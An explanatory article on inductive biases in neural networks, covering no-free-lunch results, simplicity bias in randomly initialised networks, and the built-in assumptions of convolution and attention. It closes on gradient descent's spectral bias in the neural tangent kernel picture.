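# Inductive biases in neural networks: which patterns they learn, and why these differ from human perceptual categories

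## What an inductive bias is and why a learner needs one

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. The word "bias" does not imply a fault here. Every program that generalises from examples has an inductive bias, because a finite set of examples does not determine how to treat new cases. In neural networks, the layered numerical models behind most current AI, nobody specifies these biases explicitly. They arise from how engineers build and train the network, so researchers have to find them by experiment and proof. Much of this research uses image classifiers, because researchers can compare the categories a network learns from images with the categories people see in them.

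### Learning from labelled examples

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each with one of ten labels: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses it to introduce the usual vocabulary. An input is one photograph, written as the colour values of its pixels. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including photographs nobody has taken yet. A learning algorithm receives a training sample, a list of labelled inputs, and returns a classifier.

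The function a neural network computes depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. The common version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the directions from a few examples at a time. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and the network's output for a new input depends only on that function.

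Researchers hold back some labelled examples from training, called the test set, and count the classifier's errors on them. A network could get every training example right by memorising it, so researchers use the test set to check whether it has learned anything more.

### Why the examples never settle the matter

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) study a problem small enough that all its possible inputs and functions can be counted. Each input is a set of answers to seven yes-or-no questions, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. A function assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

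Now suppose a learner is given the correct answers for 64 of the inputs. Each answer halves the number of functions that still fit, which leaves 2⁶⁴ of them (about 2 × 10¹⁹), one for every way of filling in the other 64 answers. For any input the learner has not seen, exactly half of the remaining functions output yes and half output no, whatever the 64 known answers were, even if all of them were yes. A learner that picks one of these functions uniformly at random will therefore get 32 of the 64 unseen inputs right on average, and about three times in four it will get between 28 and 36 right. More data would not improve its odds on an unseen input. Even after 127 labels, two functions remain, and they give different answers for the last input.

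The actual networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on 64 examples did much better than this on simple targets, but poorly on very complex ones. The researchers' explanation starts from the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f.

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), he also proved that a learner without bias can do no better than memorise those examples.

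### Restriction and preference

A learner can have a bias because it cannot express some functions. Mitchell's 1997 textbook calls this a restriction bias. Suppose the learner in the seven-question problem can express only conjunctions, which are rules like "yes if question 2 is yes and question 5 is no". Each question may require a yes, require a no or play no part, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 such rules, compared with 3 × 10³⁸ functions. A few examples can then determine the answer for combinations the learner has never seen, as the online textbook ArtInt illustrates with a similar case. But if the correct rule is "yes if question 2 or question 5 is yes", the learner cannot find it with any amount of data.

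A preference bias ranks functions without excluding any. Decision-tree learners, which classify inputs through a branching series of tests, can represent any yes-or-no function but favour small trees. Enough data can lead a learner to choose a function it ranks low, but no amount of data lets it learn a function that a restriction bias excludes.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls preferences "soft inductive biases" and illustrates one with a high-order polynomial. Each coefficient wⱼ, which multiplies xʲ, has a penalty of γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the total penalty on the x term and 1,024 on the x¹⁰ term. When the data lie on a straight line, many high-order curves pass through every point, but the line has the lowest penalty. When the data bend, the fit uses higher terms because they reduce the error by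 more than they add to the penalty. Wilson fitted a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty to three problems of differing complexity, using training sets of different sizes. In every case, it did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial.

### Networks that can fit anything

A neural network's structure limits the functions it can learn, and this limit alone might explain what it does learn. If the network can reach few enough functions, a good fit to the training data is already evidence that it has found a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and training standard networks on the result, with the settings unchanged.

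| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (convolutional) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | random | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, guessing would give 10 per cent. The networks had memorised tens of thousands of meaningless labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the real ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Convolutional networks also fitted images of pure noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can give any labels to n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10's size, this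 is about 103,000 weights, and the Inception network in the table has 1.65 million.

A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can also represent functions that classify every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. Training on true labels does not produce those functions. The runs in the table used no regularisation (measures that discourage complicated fits), yet Inception still classified almost 86 per cent of the test images correctly. Limits on what the network can represent cannot explain this result, so the explanation must be a preference for some of the functions that fit the training data over others.

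The table also compares the two networks when trained on the true labels. Both fit the same training photographs perfectly, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points, so they must have learned different functions. Because the architectures differ in several ways, the gap cannot be attributed to convolution alone.

Wilson accepts the paper's result but disputes its title. A 150th-order polynomial with a suitable penalty can also fit pure noise exactly and still describe structured data sensibly, so the behaviour is not unique to neural networks, and Wilson thinks decades-old theories already explain it. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree with him about whether a preference for simple functions explains good generalisation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The early training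 sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, which means that the networks had not simply stored the labels in a lookup table, but had also learned something about the images themselves.

### Where the bias comes from

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) attributes a network's inductive bias to its architecture, its initial weights, the optimisation algorithm and the rest of the training procedure, including when to stop, how to regularise and which loss to use. Theorists mostly study the architecture, initial weights and optimisation algorithm.

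Two architectures dominate work on images. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position. Wilson describes it as a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) with the long-range weights deleted and many of the remaining weights forced to be equal. This is a restriction bias towards local patterns that count the same wherever they appear. If an object moves across the picture, the network's internal response should move with it, which is called translation equivariance. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Its design imposes less equivariance, but the network can learn it. Wilson cites measurements by Gruver and colleagues in which trained ViTs were even more translation equivariant than CNNs, whose built-in equivariance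 is reduced by sampling errors called aliasing.

The function a network learns depends partly on its initialisation, the starting point for gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues trained the same network on the same examples from 1,000 random starting points, and it reached many different functions that all fit the training set perfectly. The optimiser also affects which solution the network reaches. Architecture can affect which functions a network tends to learn even when it doesn't restrict which ones the network can represent. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) gives an example from the theory of linear networks, which have no non-linear steps. The convolutional and fully connected versions can represent exactly the same functions, but training can favour different ones in each.

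The training data also shape the result, because they determine which functions fit, and the bias selects among those. Data augmentation belongs with the data, since it adds altered copies of the training images, for instance randomly cropped or with changed brightness, under their original labels. Zhang and colleagues class it as a regulariser, and in their experiments random cropping alone raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.31 per cent. Engineers use augmentation for the same ends as architecture, such as making a network recognise a cat when it is shifted within the image. Separating the two still helps when looking for causes, since a network may ignore colour because of its architecture or because someone scrambled the colours in its training images.

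### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no inductive bias is best overall. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a learner that guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Whatever method the learner follows, it makes no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on one, because each pattern of right and wrong guesses corresponds to exactly one history. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore wrong half the time, even a perverse one that expects tasty oatmeal after two bad days because they were bad. The same holds in general for two-label problems. If all possible targets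 count equally, every learner has an expected error of one half on unseen examples.

The weak point is counting all targets equally. This assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones, as in the seven-question problem, and it makes learning impossible by construction. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers a different weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the equal weighting needs a justification just as much, and that Wolpert gave none. They keep a more modest claim that requires no averaging: any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This shows that no bias suits every problem, but not that all biases are equally good for the problems people actually have.

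Real problems do not look like uniform random draws from all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real datasets and their labels can be shortened by far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and found that CNNs designed for photographs still generalised on them. The same bias can evidently help with problems that seem to have little in common.

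### Human categories and new distributions

For photographs, the learner's target is usually a human perceptual category, which is a group of things that people see as the same kind. People's naming, sorting or similarity judgements show which things they group together. The labels in a dataset record how people grouped those particular pictures, but not what they based the grouping on.

A person who sees a photograph of a seaplane moored in a harbour notices the wings and tail and calls it an airplane. Suppose a network was trained on photographs in which every ship was on water and no airplane was. If it had learned to classify by the water, it would output "ship". The training labels don't rule out that answer, because outline and background always agreed in the training photographs. Both are cues, properties of the input that carry information about the label. People have biases too.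 *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman, 2018) discusses the shape bias of young children, who tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape and can learn "fork" from one fork or a handful.

An ordinary test set would hardly reveal the difference between the two rules. Learning theory normally assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from the same probability distribution. A test set held back from the original collection roughly meets this condition, so its images are in distribution. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a seaplane on the water, the two rules would differ on about one image in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Photographs taken at a seaplane base are out of distribution because they come from a different source, where water is no longer correlated with ships. Researchers call such a change distribution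 shift. Goldblum and colleagues warn against confusing it with the no-free-lunch results, which concern problems that a learner generalises badly on in the first place. The network in this example has generalised well by the usual measure, but it misclassifies almost every photograph from the seaplane base.

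## How architecture makes some functions more likely than others

A network that labels a seaplane "ship" has learned one of a vast number of functions that fit its training photographs. Even before training, the network's architecture (which units it has, how they connect, and which weights they share) makes some functions far more likely than others, and some almost impossible. To measure this effect separately from the effect of training, researchers draw the weights at random, check which function the untrained network computes, and repeat this many times.

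### Drawing functions at random

In the seven-question problem, one draw works as follows. Choose every weight from some distribution, for example a bell curve centred on zero. Run the network on all 128 possible inputs and write down its answers as a string of 128 ones and zeros. That string is the function. The prior P(f) is the share of draws that produce the string f, or in symbols

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

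Here θ is the full set of weights and p(θ) is the distribution they are drawn from. The bracket equals 1 if the network with weights θ computes f, and 0 otherwise. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the mapping from weights to functions the "parameter-function map". P(f) measures how much of the weight space maps to f.

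The biases of a single unit with two inputs can be worked out by hand. The inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, and the unit outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, so a uniform choice among them would give each a probability of 6.25 per cent. If w₁, w₂ and b are instead drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the output is the same for all inputs in 54 per cent of draws, split equally between always yes and always no. Twelve other functions, such as "x₁ and x₂", get about 2 or 4 per cent each. "Exactly one of x₁ and x₂" and its opposite never occur, because no choice of the three numbers produces them. The unit therefore has a restriction bias against these two functions and a strong preference among the other fourteen.

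Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same by computer for the seven-question problem, using a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative values with zero. This network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions, so limits on what it can express have hardly any effect. The researchers drew up to 10¹⁰ sets of weights and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1 per cent of draws, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely. Even ten billion draws can include only functions near the top of the ranking, so the full range of about 39 orders of magnitude is an extrapolation. However, the curve has no adjustable parameters, and it hardly changed when the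 researchers drew the weights from other distributions.

### Measuring complexity

The common functions also turned out to be the simple ones. The ideal measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, which Goldblum and colleagues applied to datasets. No procedure can calculate it for every string, so researchers use a substitute based on data compression.

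The usual choice is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a 1976 compression algorithm. The algorithm reads the string from one end and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. The string 010101… yields three words: 0, 1, and the rest, which only repeats what came before. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words from both ends, take the average and multiply it by log₂ n for a string of n bits. A string of identical bits is assigned log₂ n. For 128 bits, log₂ n is 7, so "always yes" has a complexity of 7 and the alternating string has 21. One of the targets they trained networks on had a complexity of 84, which corresponds to an average of twelve words.

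The measure depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, as the paper acknowledges. In ordinary counting order, "yes if the answer to question 7 is yes" gives the alternating string, but in a scrambled order the same function would look much more complex. The researchers therefore also tried other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. All of them correlated with P(f), though they did not always agree with one another.

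The relation between probability and complexity takes the form of an upper bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this bound from their group's earlier work on input-output maps in general, which also covered RNA folding and a model of option prices.

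The idea behind the bound comes from coding theory. Anyone who knew the architecture and the distribution of the weights could in principle work out the probability of every function and give the probable ones short codewords. A function that turns up once in 1,024 random draws of the weights would get a codeword of about 10 bits. The codeword and a description of the architecture together specify the function, so a probable function must have a short description, provided the architecture takes few bits to describe compared with a typical function. The bound also requires that many settings of the weights lead to the same function, that the map from weights to functions is non-linear, and that this map does not mostly produce strings that look random but come from a short program. The researchers call the last condition the least understood.

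The evidence for an actual bias comes from the sampling. The upper bound isn't enough, because a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it, and a simple function's probability can be far below it. In a more realistic test, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled the weights of a four-layer CNN 250 times and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The probability of a labelling again fell as its complexity rose. They estimated these probabilities with a mathematical approximation, since no labelling of 1,000 photographs would come up often enough to count.

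### Why the bias must be exponential

The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ. About a million functions have a complexity of 20 bits, and about 10³⁶ have a complexity of 120 bits. Suppose a network were a trillion times more likely to produce any given 20-bit function than any given 120-bit one. A random draw would still be about 10¹⁸ times more likely to produce a 120-bit function than a 20-bit one, because there are about 10³⁰ times as many of them.

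The number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity K, so only an exponential preference for simplicity can offset this growth. If P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, each additional bit halves the probability of each function, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. A weaker exponential preference leaves complex functions more likely in total. With 2^(−0.9K), the 120-bit functions together are about a thousand times as likely as the 20-bit ones, and with 2^(−0.5K), about 10¹⁵ times as likely.

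Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) that in ordinary networks, the probability of a function, P(f), falls with its complexity at almost exactly the rate that cancels the growth in the number of functions. They define P(K) as the sum of P(f) over all functions of complexity K. If functions are chosen uniformly, P(K) doubles with every bit of complexity, so about half of all functions have the maximum complexity. For an ordinary network, P(K) is nearly flat, so simple and complex functions have comparable total probabilities.

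### Turning the bias down

Earlier studies had shown that networks are biased towards simple functions and that they generalise well, but not that the bias causes the generalisation. Researchers could not test this by weakening the bias in ReLU networks, because changing the scale of the random weights barely affects it. Mingard and colleagues solved this problem by using tanh units, which pass their input through an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. When the initial weights are large, a network with many tanh layers becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs.

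Their network was fully connected, with ten layers of width 40. They drew its weights 10⁸ times from a normal distribution whose standard deviation ranged from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, P(f) was similar to that of a ReLU network. The bias towards simple functions weakened as the standard deviation rose, but even at 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was too little to offset the much larger number of complex functions, so P(K) was heavily weighted towards high complexity.

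For each target function, the researchers then started networks from 1,000 random settings at scale 1 and at scale 8. They trained them on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64.

| Learner | Total probability by complexity, P(K) | Simple targets | Very complex targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh network, weight scale 1 | nearly flat | much better than chance | poor |
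| tanh network, weight scale 8 | mostly complex functions | clearly worse than at scale 1 | poor |
| uniform choice among functions that fit | doubles with each bit | chance | chance |

As expected, the function that networks learned most often at scale 1 was simpler than the target, while the functions learned at scale 8 were typically more complex. The scale-1 network's advantage shrank as the targets grew more complex.

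In another experiment, with training sets of 100 inputs, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. Errors were lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the limit further, the uniform learner's errors grew linearly, while the scale-1 network's errors hardly changed because it almost never learned the additional functions. Its strong preference for simpler functions had much the same effect as a complexity limit, but did not require knowing the target's complexity in advance.

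This is better evidence than a correlation because the units, width and depth stayed the same throughout. The manipulation is not perfectly clean, though, because larger weights also change where gradient descent starts and how it proceeds. Whether trained networks really follow P(f) needs separate evidence. Most runs used a variant of gradient descent that returns more often to examples the network has recently got wrong, because the standard method often failed to fit the data in earlier work with such small networks. Mingard and colleagues report broadly the same results with other optimisers, losses and units.

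The researchers also tested image data, training fully connected tanh networks of width 200 on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Larger initial weights and more layers both raised the test error. On MNIST they also estimated P(K), using a measure of how densely the boundaries between classes fill the space of inputs, and raising the weight scale from 1 to 2 shifted probability towards complex functions. When they gave a quarter or half of the training images wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, the gap between the networks narrowed, as it had in the small problem. These systems were too large for the full calculation, so the researchers base their argument on how closely the results resemble those from the small problem. They did not test CNNs or transformers. They claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all,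 and leave open why one well-built network does better than another.

### Which components set the preferred complexity

If changing the type of unit and the weight scale can weaken the preference for simple functions, then that preference is not inherent to neural networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the components responsible. They gave untrained networks the coordinates of points on a regular two-dimensional grid and displayed the outputs as shades of grey. Simple functions appear as smooth blobs, while complex ones look close to static. They measured complexity by the image's average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, which is higher when more of the image consists of rapid variation, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe the image, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures mostly agreed.

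| Component | Complexity of untrained networks | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | low at any depth or weight scale | rescaling leaves the shape of the function alone |
| tanh, sine or Gaussian units | rises steeply with depth and weight scale | large weights turn gentle slopes into steps or rapid waves |
| Layer normalisation | stops depending on weight scale | it resets the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread |
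| Residual connections | low for every type of unit, at any depth | they add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the non-linear steps |
| Multiplying features together, as in attention | higher, even with ReLU units | a product of two waves contains a higher frequency than either |
| Width | no effect | the contributions of the units in a layer average out |

ReLU units are stable because max(0, cx) = c·max(0, x) for any positive c. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by ten therefore multiplies its output by ten and leaves every bend in the same place. Multiplying a tanh unit's weights by ten turns its S-curve almost into a step, and several layers of steps cut the input space into many small regions. This is why Mingard and colleagues needed tanh units to vary the inductive bias.

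Teney and colleagues conclude that networks have no inherent simplicity bias. Each architecture is biased toward its own level of complexity, which happens to be low for popular designs. This is consistent with the results for ReLU networks, but it weakens the idea that any large non-linear network automatically favors simple functions. As a counterexample, they built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency. With random weights, it produced white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

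Low complexity helps only when the target is simple too. In one test, the network had to add up a list of whole numbers, divide by M and decide whether the remainder was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the correct answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 they failed on new examples, even though they could fit the training examples perfectly. Some networks with other types of unit solved all three versions once the researchers tuned a multiplier in front of each unit, and the best multiplier was larger when the target alternated faster. Still other types failed at every setting, so matching the network's complexity to the target's is not sufficient.

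The same multiplier also affected which cue a network used. Teney and colleagues paired handwritten digits with a coloured band so that both predicted the label. Networks biased toward low complexity mostly learned the colour, which has a simple linear relation to the label. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate setting of the multiplier.

To test whether the starting point matters more than the architecture, the researchers trained a simplicity-biased architecture from weights that computed a complex function. Training still did not lead to complex solutions. They also had an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (the units of text it works with), using new random weights for each sequence. The output was fairly repetitive. Replacing the model's usual units with ReLUs made it more repetitive, while tanh or sine units made it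 less so, in line with the results for small networks. The evidence is experimental and still mostly from small models, without a theory that would predict the preferred complexity of a new design.

### What convolution builds in

These components are not specific to images. A fully connected ReLU network favours simple functions of its input numbers, but it treats those numbers as an unordered list. It would learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every training and test photograph in the same way. A CNN would not, because its design contains assumptions about where the pixels are.

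A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Suppose a layer turns it into 64 maps of the same height and width, each recording how strongly some pattern is present at each position. The layer then has 3,211,264 outputs, and if every output has a weight for every input, it needs about 4.8 × 10¹¹ weights.

Convolution removes nearly all of the weights in two steps. The first, based on an assumption of locality, makes each output depend only on a small neighbourhood, typically 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. This cuts the total to about 87 million. The second shares one set of 27 weights per map across all 50,176 positions, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. This leaves 27 × 64 = 1,728 weights, not counting one offset per map.

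Weight sharing makes a convolutional layer translation equivariant, meaning that its response shifts with the input. A shifted edge meets the same filter at its new position, except near the border of the image. A fully connected layer could also have this property, but only if billions of its weights were zero and the rest repeated in exactly the right pattern. Under a prior that draws the weights at random, the probability of this is zero.

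How much does this help when training data are limited? Valle Pérez and colleagues compared a four-layer CNN with a fully connected network on 10,000 images from each of three collections, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. Fashion-MNIST, one of the three, contains pictures of clothing. They also calculated an upper limit on the expected error from the prior alone, without training anything:

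−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the expected error, m is the number of training images, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. P(U) is the probability that a network with random weights gives every training image its correct label. The formula assumes that, among the functions that fit the training images, training picks each one with probability proportional to P(f).

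| Images | Error, CNN | Error, fully connected | Limit, CNN | Limit, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 7.0% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 34.1% | 48.5% | 51.8% |

The limits for MNIST correspond to a P(U) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰ for the CNN and 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ for the fully connected network. Labelling each image by coin toss would give 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Both priors are therefore heavily biased towards the correct labels, the CNN's more so. The limits rank the two networks correctly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on Fashion-MNIST, where the networks' errors are practically equal. The limits also depend on the assumed scale of the weights, which the researchers set differently for the two networks.

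The CNN's measured advantage here is much smaller than the 33 points between Inception and a fully connected network in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which used more images, ten separate classes and a far more elaborate CNN. Infinitely wide networks provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers can calculate their predictions with a formula instead of using gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues point out that the convolutional versions do better than the fully connected ones on the standard image collections, a difference that the optimiser cannot have caused.

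### What attention leaves open

A vision transformer is built without the assumption of locality. A common version cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch n by a list of numbers, yₙ. Attention, the operation by which the patches exchange information, computes a score for every pair of patches m and n, (K yₘ)·(Q yₙ), where K and Q are tables of learned weights. It takes the exponential of each score for patch n and divides it by the sum of these exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Patch n then receives the average of V yₘ over all patches m, weighted by these shares, where V is another learned table.

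This calculation doesn't depend on distance. The patches share K, Q and V, as the positions in a CNN share filters, but a patch can draw on the opposite corner of the image as easily as on its neighbour. In a CNN made only of 3 × 3 filters, each layer extends the reach by one pixel in every direction, so an output would need 112 layers to cover the full width. This is one reason why CNNs shrink their maps. Shuffling the patches would shuffle the attention layer's outputs in the same way but leave them otherwise unchanged. To prevent this, engineers add a code for its position to each patch at the start. The network has to learn from data what the codes mean and that nearby patches tend to belong together. The only spatial assumptions in the design are that the image is divided into patches and that each patch is treated identically.

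Transformers make fewer spatial assumptions, but they still have biases. Attention computes averages, and in an average over N items each item normally counts for about 1/N. Functions whose answer can change with any single item are therefore hard for a transformer. Researchers have studied this mostly with strings of bits, where they can define the relevant property, sensitivity, exactly. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. The parity function, which computes whether the number of ones is even, has the highest possible sensitivity because every flip changes the answer. The majority function, which computes whether there are more ones than zeros, is sensitive only where the count is nearly balanced.

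Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared untrained transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. They measured each network's sensitivity, the share of single-bit flips in the input that change the output, mostly on 20-bit strings. For a function chosen uniformly at random, sensitivity is close to one half. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' sensitivities clustered at very low values and the LSTMs' did not. With the smaller initial weights that engineers actually use, both types of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

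The difference remained after training. The researchers trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until neither made any errors, and the transformers learned functions of much lower sensitivity. They then used targets that depend on only a few bits, such as parity over 4 of the 40, where flipping a bit changes the label at most a tenth of the time. With 10 per cent of the training labels wrong, the transformers still generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did badly on new strings. However, LSTMs do better than transformers on parity over all the bits.

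Parity also shows why the choice of complexity measure matters. It has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program can count the ones and report whether the total is even, but it has the maximum possible sensitivity. The bound on P(f) is only an upper bound, so a function with a short description can still be improbable, as parity is in transformers.

Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer with layer normalisation can represent parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why training fails to find suitable weights. They proved that a transformer which fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum of the loss, where slight changes to the weights ruin the fit. In their experiments, the minima for parity grew steeper as the strings got longer, while those for majority hardly changed. *Language Models,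 Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites related work on functions whose inputs are not limited to yes or no, which found that lower sensitivity goes together with flatter minima and greater robustness.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a statement about randomly drawn weights. Because attention averages over its inputs, flipping one bit out of N changes the result of an attention layer by an amount of order 1/N. A later step has to magnify that difference for the flip to change the answer. Only layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the values in a layer, can do this without limit. The division magnifies differences enormously when the spread is close to zero, but the weights that bring it that close fill only a tiny part of the parameter space.

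From this they prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has strings on which no single flip changes the answer, for all sufficiently long inputs. With L layers of width D there are at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) of them. Parity has no such string, so almost no setting of the weights computes it at every length. A uniformly random function has at least one such string with a probability of only about 63 per cent, so the result reflects a real preference and not just the make-up of the set of all functions. (Practical implementations add a small constant before dividing, to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues show that this makes matters worse: for long enough strings, such a transformer can compute only constant functions with a fixed margin of confidence.)

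The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs. At those lengths it also rules out the function that returns the first bit, although transformers learn this function easily at moderate lengths. For a network of 12 layers and width 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the formula gives about N²⁷ strings, where N is the input length in bits. Below roughly 200 bits, that is more than the number of strings that exist, so the guarantee cannot apply. The paper's experiments fill part of this gap. Untrained transformers were biased towards zero sensitivity even more strongly than the theorem requires, and the bias persisted after training. Networks trained on majority and on the first bit reached the correct pattern of sensitivities, but those trained on parity did not.

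A network with low sensitivity, whose answer rarely depends on a single bit, will usually give the same answer when one bit is corrupted. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds that this holds when the corruption appears only after training. If the training inputs contain flipped bits, the preference for low sensitivity can keep a transformer from finding the function that is correct for clean inputs. This problem does not arise for majority and parity over a few bits, because for them the best rule for noisy inputs is also the best rule for clean ones.

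## What gradient descent adds, and how much of the bias is its own

Drawing weights at random shows which functions an architecture tends to compute before training. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, whose path through the space of weights could add biases of its own. Researchers have proved that it does in simplified models. To measure how much this matters in real networks, they compare gradient descent with a search that guesses weights until some fit the data.

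### Spectral bias in a linearised network

Gradient descent is easiest to analyse when training moves the weights so little that each output changes in proportion to the changes in the weights. The gradient for a training input lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Two inputs can be compared by multiplying their gradients entry by entry and adding the products. The sum is large if a change of weights that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. The table K of these sums, for all pairs of training inputs, is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

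Let rₜ be the list of errors on the training inputs after t steps, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηK) rₜ

where I is the identity matrix. Consider two similar inputs with K = 1 for each input with itself and 0.9 between them, and let η be 0.1. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, each correction also helps the other input, and a step multiplies both errors by 1 − 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.81. If one output is too low and the other too high, the corrections nearly cancel, and a step multiplies the errors by only 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. After 20 steps, 1.5 per cent of the shared error remains, compared with 82 per cent of the opposed error.

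K has one such independent pattern of error for each input. These patterns are its eigendirections, and each has an eigenvalue λᵢ. After t steps, the error along direction i is (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ times its initial value. With η = 0.1 and t = 100, a direction with λ = 1 keeps 0.003 per cent of its error, while one with λ = 0.01 keeps about 90 per cent. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of its initial value takes 44 steps in the first case and about 4,600 in the second.

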